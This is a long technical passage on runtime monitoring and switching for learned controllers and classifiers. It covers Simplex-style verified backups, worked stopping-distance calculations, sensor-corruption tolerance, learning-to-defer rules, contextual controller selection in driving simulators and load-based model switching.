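The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true miss rate were above this bound, fewer than 5 percent of tests would have no missed errors. A single missed error raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Here n is the number of errors in the test, not the number of images. Bernhardt and colleagues used a breast ultrasound set of 780 images and kept a fifth for testing. Their basic model was right on 74 percent of the test images, leaving about 41 errors. A monitor that caught all 41 could still have a true miss rate of 7 percent.

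To show that a monitor misses no more than 1 percent of errors, engineers must test it on about 300 errors and find that it catches all of them. If the primary model is wrong on one image in 1,000, collecting that many errors takes about 300,000 labelled images, and a more accurate model would require even more.

The errors must also be independent, but errors on successive images from one landing approach are not. Dario and colleagues kept images of the same runway together when they divided their training data, because such images are too similar to count as separate evidence. If a monitor tends to catch or miss all the errors on a runway together, their test set is closer to 79 independent trials than to 2,212. Even if a monitor caught every error in 79 trials, its true miss rate could still be almost 4 percent, and that limit would apply only to runways and conditions like those in the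 test.

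## When should a verified backup controller take over?

A monitor that detects wrong outputs will usually miss some, and a test rarely contains enough errors to show that the miss rate is small. Engineers can avoid part of this problem when a machine has a dependable way to stay safe, such as braking. The monitor can then check whether a backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the primary model's next command, rather than whether the command is right. A wrong command may go through as long as there is time to recover from it.

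The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with the pilot as the primary controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system detected an imminent crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The approach does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can use it with a neural network as well as a pilot.

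### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It has a primary controller that performs well but has not been proved safe, a simpler, verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. At each step, the decision module checks the primary controller's command and hands control to the backup if the command could take the machine into a state from which the backup cannot guarantee safety.

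*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if a backup that takes over there will keep the machine within its permitted limits from then on. A machine can be within its limits but already in an unrecoverable state. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet but cannot stop in time. The decision module must therefore switch to the backup before the machine leaves the recoverable states, which may be well before it breaks any limit.

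Engineers have to verify only the backup and the decision module, so the proof does not get harder as the primary controller becomes more complex. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that this design protects only against faults in the primary controller. A bug in the decision module could still cause an accident.

### The stopping distance of a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s². From speed v with braking a, the car needs a distance of

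v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

A state is recoverable if the obstacle is farther away than this distance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same condition for a ground rover.

The decision module checks at intervals. If it runs every 0.2 seconds, the car covers 4 m between checks. A car that is 36 m away at one check would be 32 m away at the next, which is less than the 33.3 m it needs to stop. The module must therefore switch to the backup controller while the car is at least 37.3 m away.

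That figure applies if the car holds its speed until the next check. If the primary controller commands the car to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will need 39.4 m, because it will be going faster when the backup takes over. If the controller commands it to brake at 3 m/s², 35.3 m is enough. At a distance of 36 m, the decision module should reject a command to hold speed but can accept one to brake.

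Phan and colleagues list several ways to make this check. The decision module can simulate the command for one step, or calculate every state the machine might reach within that step. It can also ignore the command and add a margin for the largest change any command could cause, which takes less computation but makes the switch happen earlier than necessary.

For machines with more complicated motion, engineers can use a barrier certificate, a function that defines a set of safe states that the machine cannot leave while the backup is in control. For the car, this function could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts braking with room to spare keeps that room until it stops. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*,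 derived switching conditions automatically from such certificates. They tested the method on a microgrid, a small local electricity network, with a neural network as the primary controller. The system stayed safe even under adversarial attacks on the neural network.

The machine must also be able to deliver the force its backup commands. If the backup on a balancing machine commands 2 newtons for each degree of tilt and the motor can supply at most 20, the motor cannot push any harder once the tilt passes 10 degrees. *Learning When to Act* (2026) therefore sets the switching threshold below the angle at which the backup reaches its limit. The backup for one of its test systems, a simulated quadrotor, failed the mathematical check, but the paper kept the system to test behaviour where the proof does not apply.

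A correct proof still depends on its model of the machine. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. If the backup started braking 33.3 m from the obstacle, the calculated stopping distance on a dry road, the car would hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

### Neural Simplex returns control to the learned model

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over. This is safe, but a delivery robot that the backup has stopped will never complete its delivery. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, retrains the learned controller while the backup is in control, then gives control back to it.

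If the decision module returned control to the learned controller as soon as the immediate danger had passed, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. The module therefore uses a stricter test for returning control than for taking it away. It can simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control only if none of them would trigger another switch. Or it can wait until the machine is a set distance from the switching boundary. Neither test has to be perfect, because the module continues to check every command.

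While the backup is in charge, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, but these are run only in simulation. Training penalises commands that lead to unrecoverable states and rewards the others for good performance. Phan and colleagues prefer this to training the learned controller on the backup's commands, which could make it as cautious as the backup.

The researchers tested the penalty on a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version, the controller learned from the backup command that replaced each unrecoverable command. In the other, it learned from its own command, with a penalty attached. After a million training steps, the researchers tried each controller from 1,000 random starting states. Controllers trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every trial, and those trained with penalties gave none. One likely reason is that the replacements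 contain no examples of what to avoid. The comparison covered initial training, so it supports using penalties more directly than it supports retraining during operation.

A learned controller that regains control could also stay safe without ever finishing its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) limits this by having the backup take over whenever a step fails to reduce a measure of the remaining cost by a minimum amount. If the measure starts at 12 and must fall by at least 0.5 per step, the learned controller either reaches its goal or hands over within 25 steps.

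### Black-Box Simplex checks the backup's plan at runtime

Some controllers work well as backups in practice but are too complex to verify in advance. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, credits Mehmood and colleagues with removing the need for advance verification. Their Black-Box Simplex carries out the proof at runtime, when a decision is made, rather than during design.

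In the car example, the backup would propose a complete plan, such as 17 successive commands to brake. The decision module checks whether the car would stay safe if it carried out the primary controller's next command and then this plan. If so, it allows the command and stores the plan. If the check fails or takes too long, the decision module uses the plan stored in the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. Safety therefore depends on the checking software and its model of the car, not on how the backup produced the plan, although a bad backup can cause unnecessary stops.

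In case studies, this design kept groups of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the neural networks in the aircraft study sometimes gave unsafe commands. Its drawback is the amount of calculation it requires. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that runtime proofs may not finish in time on a small onboard computer.

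### Choosing among several verified backups

Jäger and colleagues did most of the calculation in advance and gave the decision module more than one backup. All the backups were verified, unlike the learned models that other systems choose between. They tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. One backup drove at 1.0 m/s and could recover from more states, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and recovered faster.

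Computing the recoverable states for paths of different curvature took about 100 minutes for each backup. During operation, the decision module considers only the curvatures the robot is about to meet. On a gentle left-hand bend, for example, it can accept a state even if the backup would fail from that state on a sharp right-hand bend. The primary controller can continue as long as at least one backup could recover, and the system can switch to the faster backup during a recovery.

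The researchers first simulated the simplified equations from their proof, reversing the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each run. The robot stayed within 1 m of its path in all 1,000 runs with each arrangement of backups, although the decision module looked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. At the switch, the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path with both backups and 0.41 m off with the slower backup alone, so the second backup gave the primary controller slightly more freedom.

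The real robot strayed much farther from its path. The table gives its largest deviation, in metres, on three circular tracks after the researchers injected faults.

| How far ahead the decision module looked | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

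The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so a rule that was safe in theory failed on every track. Looking further ahead compensates for these effects by making the system switch earlier. With a lookahead of 0.50 seconds, only the system with two backups exceeded the 1 m limit. This happened when it switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery, so having more than one backup created a new way to fail.

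Jäger and colleagues then used a neural network trained on a person's driving as the primary controller on an urban test track. With both backups and a 0.60-second horizon, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in three runs. Each run needed only one brief intervention, so the test provides little evidence about rare failures.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against calling a system "safe" without saying whether the claim rests on a formal proof or on good results on hardware. The delivery robot has a proof for its simplified equations, but the evidence for its 0.75-second horizon comes from experiments.

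### Why the first breach may be too early

Crossing a warning threshold does not always mean the backup has to act. Many cars use time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, as a warning signal. The table compares a two-second threshold with the distance the backup needs, assuming the same brakes and decision cycle as before.

| Speed | Distance at which time to collision reaches 2 s | Distance at which the backup must take over |
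|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 37.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 81 m |

A car approaching a queue at 5 m/s and braking gently at 2 m/s² will stop after 6.25 m. If the queue is 10 m away, the car has just reached the two-second threshold, but it will stop with 3.75 m to spare. Emergency braking would interrupt a controller that is already stopping the car in time. At 30 m/s, the same threshold is dangerous because it triggers the brakes 21 m too late.

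A better rule is to set a deadline at the last point when the backup can still succeed. The primary controller may continue after a warning, and the backup takes over only if the deadline arrives before the danger has passed. In the queue example, the backup never takes over because the danger always passes before the deadline.

Calculating the deadline is harder when the exact limits of recovery are unknown. Proofs usually cover only some of the recoverable states, so a machine can leave the proven region while the backup could still save it. Some systems extend the proof at runtime, which takes computing time. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, for example, verify the backup in advance to find a first set of recoverable states. Their system then extends this set during operation to suit the primary controller, which can then stay active as much as possible. However, switching later leaves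 less room for errors in the model of the machine, and such errors caused most of the delivery robot's trouble.

### What a Simplex monitor added to a language-guided car

*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on LMDrive, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images, laser scans and written instructions. Each arrangement was tested five times on 16 routes, with a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

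One monitor braked whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. It lowered the score of one version of LMDrive from 32.5 to 22.0, because false alarms made the car stop and restart until it ran out of time. Infraction penalties also got worse, so the extra braking did not make the driving safer by this measure.

The other monitor used a Simplex switch, designed to hand control to a rule-based driver if the model steered against a turn instruction before a junction or if the car failed to move when it should. Neither condition occurred in 96 logged runs, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether switching would have helped. The backup would also have had the simulator's exact map and the true positions of other road users, which a real car lacks.

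Adding the monitor still changed the results, because its software limited steering and throttle at all times. The monitor raised the score slightly, from 32.5 to 33.2, with LMDrive's ordinary instructions, but lowered it from 40.5 to 35.7 when the model received more detailed descriptions of hazards. Li and colleagues think that the detailed descriptions led the model to steer sharply around hazards and that the limits cut these movements short. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, because none of their ten arrangements had the monitor without the limits.

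### When the measured state is wrong

A Simplex proof usually assumes that the decision module has the machine's true state. Phan and colleagues make this assumption and note that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past measurements is error-prone. If a neural network supplies the measurements, its errors can cause the system to fail even when the backup controller and switching rule are correct.

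Suppose a network overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 10 percent. When the car is 33.9 m away, the network reports just over 37.3 m, so the decision module lets the car continue. At the next check the car is only 29.9 m away. The backup brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 6.4 m/s.

A safety margin solves this if engineers know the largest possible error. If that error were 10 percent, switching at a reported distance of 41.1 m would be early enough. But calibration on labelled examples usually provides only the rate at which errors exceed a margin. If 99.9 percent of estimates fall within the margin, a car that makes five decisions a second will still get about 18 estimates an hour that fall outside it. A single bad estimate may be harmless because another follows 0.2 seconds later, but in fog many estimates in a row may be wrong in the same direction.

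In a preprint about learned control of mobile-phone networks, Al-Eryani asked how many corrupted measurements a decision module can tolerate. If one sensor measures the distance to an obstacle as 50 m and another measures it as 30 m, and either could be corrupted, no calculation can show which is right. With three sensors measuring the same distance, a majority vote can reject one corrupted measurement.

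More generally, an attacker may control any q measurements. The decision module can guarantee safety without intervening too early only if the state can still be worked out after any 2q measurements are removed. The number is 2q because an attacker who alters q measurements can make the readings also fit a second state, in which a different q measurements would be the false ones. Al-Eryani proved that this condition is sufficient when the measurements contain no noise. With noise, it is still necessary but not always sufficient.

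The decision module only has to determine whether the machine is on the safe side of the boundary, which does not always require the whole state. In a simulated network of six cells, it could tolerate one corrupted measurement if every cell had to stay within limits, but three if only the total load mattered. With three trusted counters, which the attacker could not reach, the number of corrupted measurements it could tolerate rose from two to six.

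When the measurements leave several states possible, the decision module can act on the worst of them. In the example with two sensors, it would treat the obstacle as 30 m away and brake. This keeps the car safe but allows anyone who controls one sensor to stop it at will. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the safe limit was 1, and a module that used the state chosen by the attacker let the network reach 52.9. A module that acted on the worst case kept the peak at 0.58 but had to hand over to the backup.

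Even without an attacker, a neural network that processes camera images may make errors with no known limit in unfamiliar conditions. Measurements from the same image can also be wrong together, so they are not the independent checks that outvoting requires. Engineers can add a monitor that rejects doubtful estimates, but the guarantee then depends on how many errors the monitor misses.

Imperfect measurements also weaken one of the main advantages of Simplex, which is that engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the safety proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying these systems makes the proof depend on the primary controller. In the camera example, this could happen if engineers measured the camera's errors while a cautious controller was driving. A new controller that takes bends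 faster may produce different images and larger errors, so the old safety margin might be too small even though the backup and the switching rule are the same.

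## How does a system choose among several learned models?

Many tasks have no verified backup, or have one that is too slow or cautious for regular use. In these cases, the system can switch to another learned model. But that model can also be wrong, so the system has to compare the two models rather than evaluate only the primary one.

### The deferral rule

Research on "learning to defer" asks when a model should pass an input to an expert, which may be a person or another model. Suppose the primary model has a probability p₁(x) of being right on input x, and the alternative has a probability p₂(x). An error costs 1, and switching costs c, for example in computing time. Keeping the input has an expected cost of 1 − p₁(x), and switching has an expected cost of 1 − p₂(x) + c. The system should therefore switch when

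p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved the rule for a switching cost of zero. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a constant cost. If the alternative is always right, p₂ is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's rule, with c as the penalty for withholding an answer.

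A switch based only on the primary model's confidence can choose the worse model. Suppose the primary model is right on 55 percent of hazy images and the alternative on 50 percent. On night images, the primary model is right 85 percent of the time and the alternative 97 percent. The table shows the results for 100 images of each kind, assuming that the confidence scores match these percentages and switching has no overhead.

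| Policy | Hazy images right | Night images right | Total right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never switch | 55 | 85 | 140 |
| Switch if the primary model's confidence is below 0.70 | 50 | 85 | 135 |
| Always switch | 50 | 97 | 147 |
| Deferral rule | 55 | 97 | 152 |

The confidence threshold gives the worst result because it sends the hazy images to the alternative model, which is weaker on them, and keeps the night images, on which the alternative is stronger. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold that sends the night images to the alternative also sends the hazy ones.

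When the switch chooses the wrong model, the result is worse by the difference between the two sides of the rule, which here is 0.05 for each hazy image and 0.12 for each night image. The choice therefore matters little when the two models are almost equally good.

### When is the primary model's confidence enough?

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a confidence threshold works as well as the deferral rule if p₁ ranks the inputs in the same order as p₁ − p₂. The simplest case is an alternative model that has the same chance of being right on every input. If that chance is 95 percent and the penalty for switching is 0.05, the system should switch whenever p₁ is below 0.90.

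They identified three situations in which confidence can mislead the switch:

- The alternative is a specialist, so it may do worse than the primary model on inputs outside its specialty.
- Some labels are random, so neither model can predict them and switching wastes computation.
- The inputs have changed since training, and the two models cope with the change differently.

The test of the specialist case used a general ImageNet classifier as the primary model and a larger network, trained on every dog photograph but only some of the others, as the alternative. When the alternative was trained on all the other photographs too, comparing both models' confidence worked little better than using the primary model's confidence alone. When it was trained on only 2 or 4 percent of them, the comparison gave significantly higher accuracy, because the switch could send it mainly dog photographs.

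However, the system has to run the alternative model to read its confidence. That may be acceptable if both models already run all the time for safety, but not if the aim is to save computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network that uses the primary model's class probabilities to predict the benefit of switching. In one version, the training target was 1 if only the alternative was right, −1 if only the primary model was right, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary error predictor instead learns to flag every error by the primary model, even when the alternative would also be wrong.

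The small network improved accuracy in all three situations, but it could overfit. When the specialist's training included 8 percent of the photographs without dogs, the specialist's strengths were harder to predict, and the small network learned a rule that worked well on its training data but did not generalize to new images.

### Training the primary model to defer

Engineers who can retrain the primary model can teach it to classify and to defer to an expert at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag did this by adding a "defer" output beside the ordinary classes. Training always rewards the correct label, but it rewards deferring only on examples the expert gets right.

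A model that can leave some inputs to an expert can concentrate on those the expert handles badly. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A model that can only draw a straight boundary does badly on both groups when fitted to them together, but it can fit the smaller group well if it leaves the larger one to the expert.

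Later work extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that some of these extensions have the same weakness as the original. Training may fail to find a model that makes no errors when combined with the experts, even if the permitted models include one. A model that has learned to rely on one expert may also need retraining when that expert is replaced.

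### Controllers for sun and rain

For a moving vehicle, the best choice of model may depend on the conditions more than on any single image. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, describe a monitor that chooses among several learned controllers according to the weather, the road and the traffic. These conditions are the context variables. For each controller, the monitor estimates the probability that it will break a safety rule, such as staying in its lane:

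P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·ξ)).

Here ξ is a list of numbers describing the context, and θ is a list of weights the monitor has learned for that controller. The monitor multiplies each context number by its weight and adds the results to get θ·ξ. It then chooses the controller with the lowest probability of a violation. If even that probability is above a limit ε, it hands control to a fail-safe controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

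Suppose that ξ is (1, 0) in sun and (0, 1) in rain. Controller A learned mostly from sunny images and has the weights (−3, 0.5). Controller B learned mostly from rainy images and has the weights (−1, −2). Their violation probabilities are:

| Controller | Sun | Rain |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 4.7% | 62.2% |
| B | 26.9% | 11.9% |

The monitor chooses A in sun and B in rain. If half of all trips are rainy, switching this way gives a violation rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 33.5 percent for A alone and 19.4 percent for B alone. In rain, the fail-safe would drive instead of B if ε were set at 10 percent, but B would drive if ε were 15 percent.

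Averaging the two controllers' steering could lose this advantage. If B steers correctly in rain and A steers 10 degrees too far to the right, the average is 5 degrees too far to the right.

### How the monitor learns the weights

The monitor learns by testing controllers in a simulator. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues treat this as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option in a given context and sees the result of that option only. In each round:

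1. Choose the controller and context with the most uncertain estimate.
2. Run the controller in that context and record whether it breaks the safety rule.
3. Update the weights to fit all the results so far.

In the sun-and-rain example, the uncertainty for a controller tested n times in one kind of weather, with an estimated violation probability of p, is

1 / √(n · p · (1 − p)).

If A has had 50 runs in sun and 4 in rain, its uncertainty is about 0.67 in sun and 1.03 in rain. Of these two options, the learner would test A in rain next.

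Luque-Cerpa and colleagues measure how well the monitor has learned by its regret. For a given context, regret is the violation probability of the controller the monitor chooses, minus that of the best controller available. They prove that the largest regret over all contexts shrinks at least as fast as a constant times log(T)/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to 4,000 would reduce this bound by about 40 percent.

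The bound compares the monitor only with the controllers it can choose from. If A and B both leave the lane on 90 percent of snowy trips, choosing either gives zero regret. The proof also assumes that the logistic formula is correct. If the formula has one weight each for sun, rain and junctions, for example, a junction can only raise the estimated risk in both kinds of weather or lower it in both. The formula then cannot describe a controller that fails on straight roads only in rain and at junctions only in sun. Engineers could add a variable for rain at a junction, but they would have to know that the combination matters.

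### Two driving experiments

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. In the first task, a car had to stay in its lane. The context consisted of the weather and time of day (14 combinations), whether the car was at a junction, and the distance to any car ahead. In the harder task, the car also had to avoid other cars and pedestrians, and the context included the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Each main test used 15 controllers, 1,000 learning rounds and 500 test drives.

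When each controller had learned from a different narrow set of conditions, a weighted average of their outputs broke the safety rule on more than half of the lane-keeping drives and almost 90 percent of the harder drives. Using the monitor to choose a controller worked considerably better, even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 30 percent, up to 80 percent of the lane-keeping drives and 70 percent of the harder ones finished without a violation.

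The advantage depended on the controllers having different strengths. When all 15 learned from the full range of conditions, the monitor without the fail-safe did slightly worse than the average on lane keeping. When the test drives included conditions that none of the narrow controllers had learned, every method without the fail-safe broke the rule more than half the time.

On the lane-keeping task, going from 1 broadly trained controller to 15 also significantly reduced unnecessary switches to the fail-safe at the same limit. The success rate rose by only 3 percent.

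The choice of tests also mattered. In the harder task, the researchers compared their logistic monitor with a neural network trained on randomly chosen tests. When they required at least about 55 percent confidence that a controller would be safe, the neural network had a higher success rate but used the fail-safe unnecessarily about 47 percent of the time. The logistic monitor never used it unnecessarily at that setting.

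The simulator's weather came from a fixed list, whereas a real car would have to recognize the weather from its sensors. The monitor also treats all images from the same context alike. If glare from a wet road briefly causes controller B to make an error, the context is still "rain" and the monitor keeps B in control. Detecting that error would require one of the image-level monitors described earlier.

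### Using each model's record of confidence

Another approach combines a model's confidence on the current input with how informative its confidence has been recently. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025) measure how informative confidence is with meta-d′, a score from psychology. It adapts d′, a measure of how well an observer can tell two kinds of signal apart, to how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Meta-d′ is zero if the model is just as confident when wrong as when right, and it rises as the separation improves.

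For each image, the switch receives four numbers: the softmax confidence of each of two models and each model's meta-d′ over 100 recent images, which is recalculated every 50 images. The switch chooses a model, then receives the correct label and adjusts its later choices. If both models have a confidence of 0.9, it can learn to favour the one whose confidence has been a better guide to whether its answers are correct. A high meta-d′ doesn't mean that a model is accurate, however, since a model that is often wrong can still be less confident when it is wrong.

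The table shows accuracy after 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Pair of models | Better single model | Switching |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlexNet and ViT | 62.4% | 65.9% |
| AlexNet and GoogleNet | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| EfficientNet and ViT | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| EfficientNet and GoogleNet | 54.8% | 57.3% |

The gains are between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. In a test with two much more accurate models, switching raised accuracy only from 98.4 to 98.5 percent after 4,000 images.

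These results do not show that meta-d′ caused the improvement, because Trinh and colleagues compared their method only with single models. Switching based on confidence alone might have worked as well, and so might averaging the two models' outputs. The system has to run both models on every image anyway, so averaging would take no more computation.

### A small local model and a large remote one

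A system can save resources by running the alternative model only when the primary model's answer seems uncertain. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) uses a small network on the device as the primary model and a large network on a server as the alternative. Each network has its own monitor. If the local monitor rejects an answer, the device sends the input to the server. If the remote monitor also rejects the server's answer, the system raises a warning or uses a fallback.

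One example is a wildlife camera that takes a picture every 15 seconds. Most pictures show no animal, and the neural network on the camera can recognize this confidently. In fog, it may mistake a deer for a beaver with low confidence, so the camera sends the picture to the server, which identifies the deer. If mud covers the lens, both monitors reject the answers and the camera alerts the park's staff.

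The local threshold determines how many pictures the system sends to the server, and therefore the cost. The remote threshold determines how often the system refuses to answer. Engineers can change either threshold while the system is running, for example if the server becomes more expensive.

Weiss and Tonella tested the design on film reviews, software bug reports, photographs and written questions. On photographs, the local network was 67.8 percent accurate and the remote one 85.2 percent. Sending a random half of the photographs to the server would therefore give an accuracy of about 76.5 percent. When the system used the local monitor to choose which half to send, it was almost as accurate as the remote network alone. The same was true of the other three tasks.

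In two of the four tasks, the combined system was more accurate than the remote network. This can happen when the local network is right on some inputs that the remote one gets wrong. Suppose the local network answers 500 of 1,000 inputs and gets 490 right, while the remote network would have got 480 of those 500 right. The combined system then gets 10 more inputs right than the remote network would alone, with half as many remote requests.

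The local monitor still uses only the primary model's confidence, so this design works best when the remote network is good at almost everything. It would send the picture taken through the muddy lens, which the deferral rule would not do because the server cannot identify the picture either. The remote monitor blocks the wrong answer, but only after the system has made a useless request.

### Switching for speed and load

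A web service may need to switch models because it has too many requests, even if the current model is accurate. *Towards Self-Adaptive Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Through QoS-Aware Model Switching* (Kulkarni, Marda and Vaidhyanathan, 2023) presents AdaMLS, a system that chooses among five versions of the YOLOv5 object detector. The smallest takes about 45 milliseconds per image, so it can process about 22 images a second. The largest is much more accurate but takes 766 milliseconds, so it can process little more than one image a second.

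AdaMLS uses a standard control loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. The knowledge comes from running all five models on the same test images beforehand and recording their speed and confidence. During operation, the loop works as follows:

1. Monitor: record the request rate, the number of waiting images, and the speed and confidence of recent results.
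2. Analyse: check whether the current model can keep up with the requests, or whether there is time for a slower one. If a change seems necessary, wait 0.25 seconds before going on, to avoid needless switches.
3. Plan: from the models that can keep up, choose the one with the highest expected confidence.
4. Execute: switch to that model, or keep the current one if it is still the best choice.

Kulkarni and colleagues sent the system 25,000 images, at up to 28 a second. They compared it with the smallest model alone and with a rule that switches models at fixed request rates.

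| | Smallest model | Simple rule | AdaMLS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of switches | none | 49 | 308 |
| Average confidence | 0.535 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| Average response time | 0.28 s | 1.94 s | 0.47 s |
| Responses outside the time limits | 365 | 7,731 | 927 |

AdaMLS achieved about the same confidence as the simple rule and responded four times as fast. Its reported combined score for speed and confidence was up to 39 percent higher than the smallest model's. That score is hard to interpret because the published formula gives more points to slower responses between the limits of 0.1 and 1 second. The table's separate figures for speed and confidence are more informative.

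None of these figures measures accuracy, because the test images had no labels and AdaMLS uses the model's own confidence in place of correctness. If a model starts making wrong predictions with high confidence in new conditions, the system may keep it or even switch to it. This kind of switching manages speed and load, but catching errors would require a separate monitor.

Marda, Kulkarni and Vaidhyanathan (2024) built SWITCH, a test platform that lets researchers compare switching rules on the same service. Users upload images and a pattern of requests, choose a rule or write their own, and watch the results on a dashboard.

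### Oscillation and switching delay

When two models are almost equally good, a system can oscillate, or switch rapidly back and forth between them. Suppose controller A has a 0.90 chance of staying safe and the estimate for B varies between 0.88 and 0.92. If the system always uses the controller with the higher estimate, it switches every time B's estimate crosses 0.90. If it switches only when the other controller is better by more than 0.05, it keeps A until B's estimate rises above 0.95, and the same margin applies to switching back. A larger margin prevents more needless switches but also delays useful ones.

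The harm from oscillation depends on what each switch does. AdaMLS switched six times as often as the simple rule, but each switch took less than 0.01 seconds, so all 308 took about 3 seconds at most. In a car, two controllers might both be safe but steer differently, and alternating between them could make the car swerve. In an example drive from Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, the monitor switched to one controller after a junction, then soon switched to another. They learned each controller's violation probability from drives that used only that controller, so the probabilities don't include any danger from switching.

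To switch quickly, AdaMLS and SWITCH load all their models into memory in advance, but a small device may not have room for them. Checking whether a switch is necessary takes time. At 28 requests a second, 7 more images arrive during the 0.25-second wait in AdaMLS. That is a short queue for a web service, but a moving car needs a safety margin to cover such a delay.

### Late feedback

A switch that learns from its results can adapt only as quickly as those results arrive. The system of Trinh and colleagues receives the correct label after every image. Even so, if a model starts to fail just after its meta-d′ is updated, the score will not change for another 50 images, and half of the window will still predate the failure at that point. It takes 100 images for the window to contain only new results. That is 25 minutes for a wildlife camera that takes a picture every 15 seconds, if someone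 labels each picture immediately. If a ranger labels the pictures once a week, the switch may rely on the failing model for a week.

Feedback may also be available for only one of the models. When two classifiers process the same image, a single label shows whether each was right, but when controller A drives a car, the outcome under controller B is never observed. If B has been retrained and is now better, a monitor that always chooses A gets no evidence of the improvement. To get that evidence, it would have to let B drive occasionally, at some risk, or test B in a simulator, where a crash does no harm.

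## Do the alternative models fail on the same inputs?

The deferral rule compares two models' chances of being right on each input, so switching can help only if the alternative is right on enough of the inputs that the primary model gets wrong. The alternative's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, because the monitor tends to reject inputs that are hard for the primary model, and these may be hard for the alternative too.

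### The error rate of a switched system

Let e be the primary model's error rate, r the share of its errors that the monitor catches, and f the share of its right outputs that the monitor rejects. Let q1 be the alternative's error rate on the caught errors and q0 its error rate on the false alarms. Three kinds of error remain after switching:

- errors that the monitor misses, e(1 − r)
- caught errors that the alternative also gets wrong, e·r·q1
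- right outputs that the alternative replaces with wrong ones, (1 − e)·f·q0

The system's error rate is their sum:

E = e(1 − r) + e·r·q1 + (1 − e)·f·q0.

The table applies this to 1,000 inputs with e = 0.10, r = 0.7 and f = 0.1. The monitor catches 70 errors, misses 30 and raises 90 false alarms. In both columns, the alternative model is wrong on 15 percent of all inputs.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
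|---|---:|---:|
| Alternative's error rate on caught errors (q1) | 15% | 60% |
| Alternative's error rate on false alarms (q0) | 15% | 10% |
| Missed errors | 30 | 30 |
| Caught errors that the alternative gets wrong | 10.5 | 42 |
| Right outputs replaced with wrong ones | 13.5 | 9 |
| Total errors | 54 | 81 |

If the errors are independent, the alternative is equally likely to fail whether or not the primary model has failed, and the system's error rate is 5.4 percent. If the errors overlap, the rate is 8.1 percent, slightly below the primary model's 10 percent. A perfect monitor (r = 1, f = 0) would lower these rates to 1.5 and 6 percent. No switch between the two models can do better, because both models fail on those shares of inputs.

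Switching does harm when the alternative introduces more errors than it corrects:

(1 − e)·f·q0 > e·r·(1 − q1).

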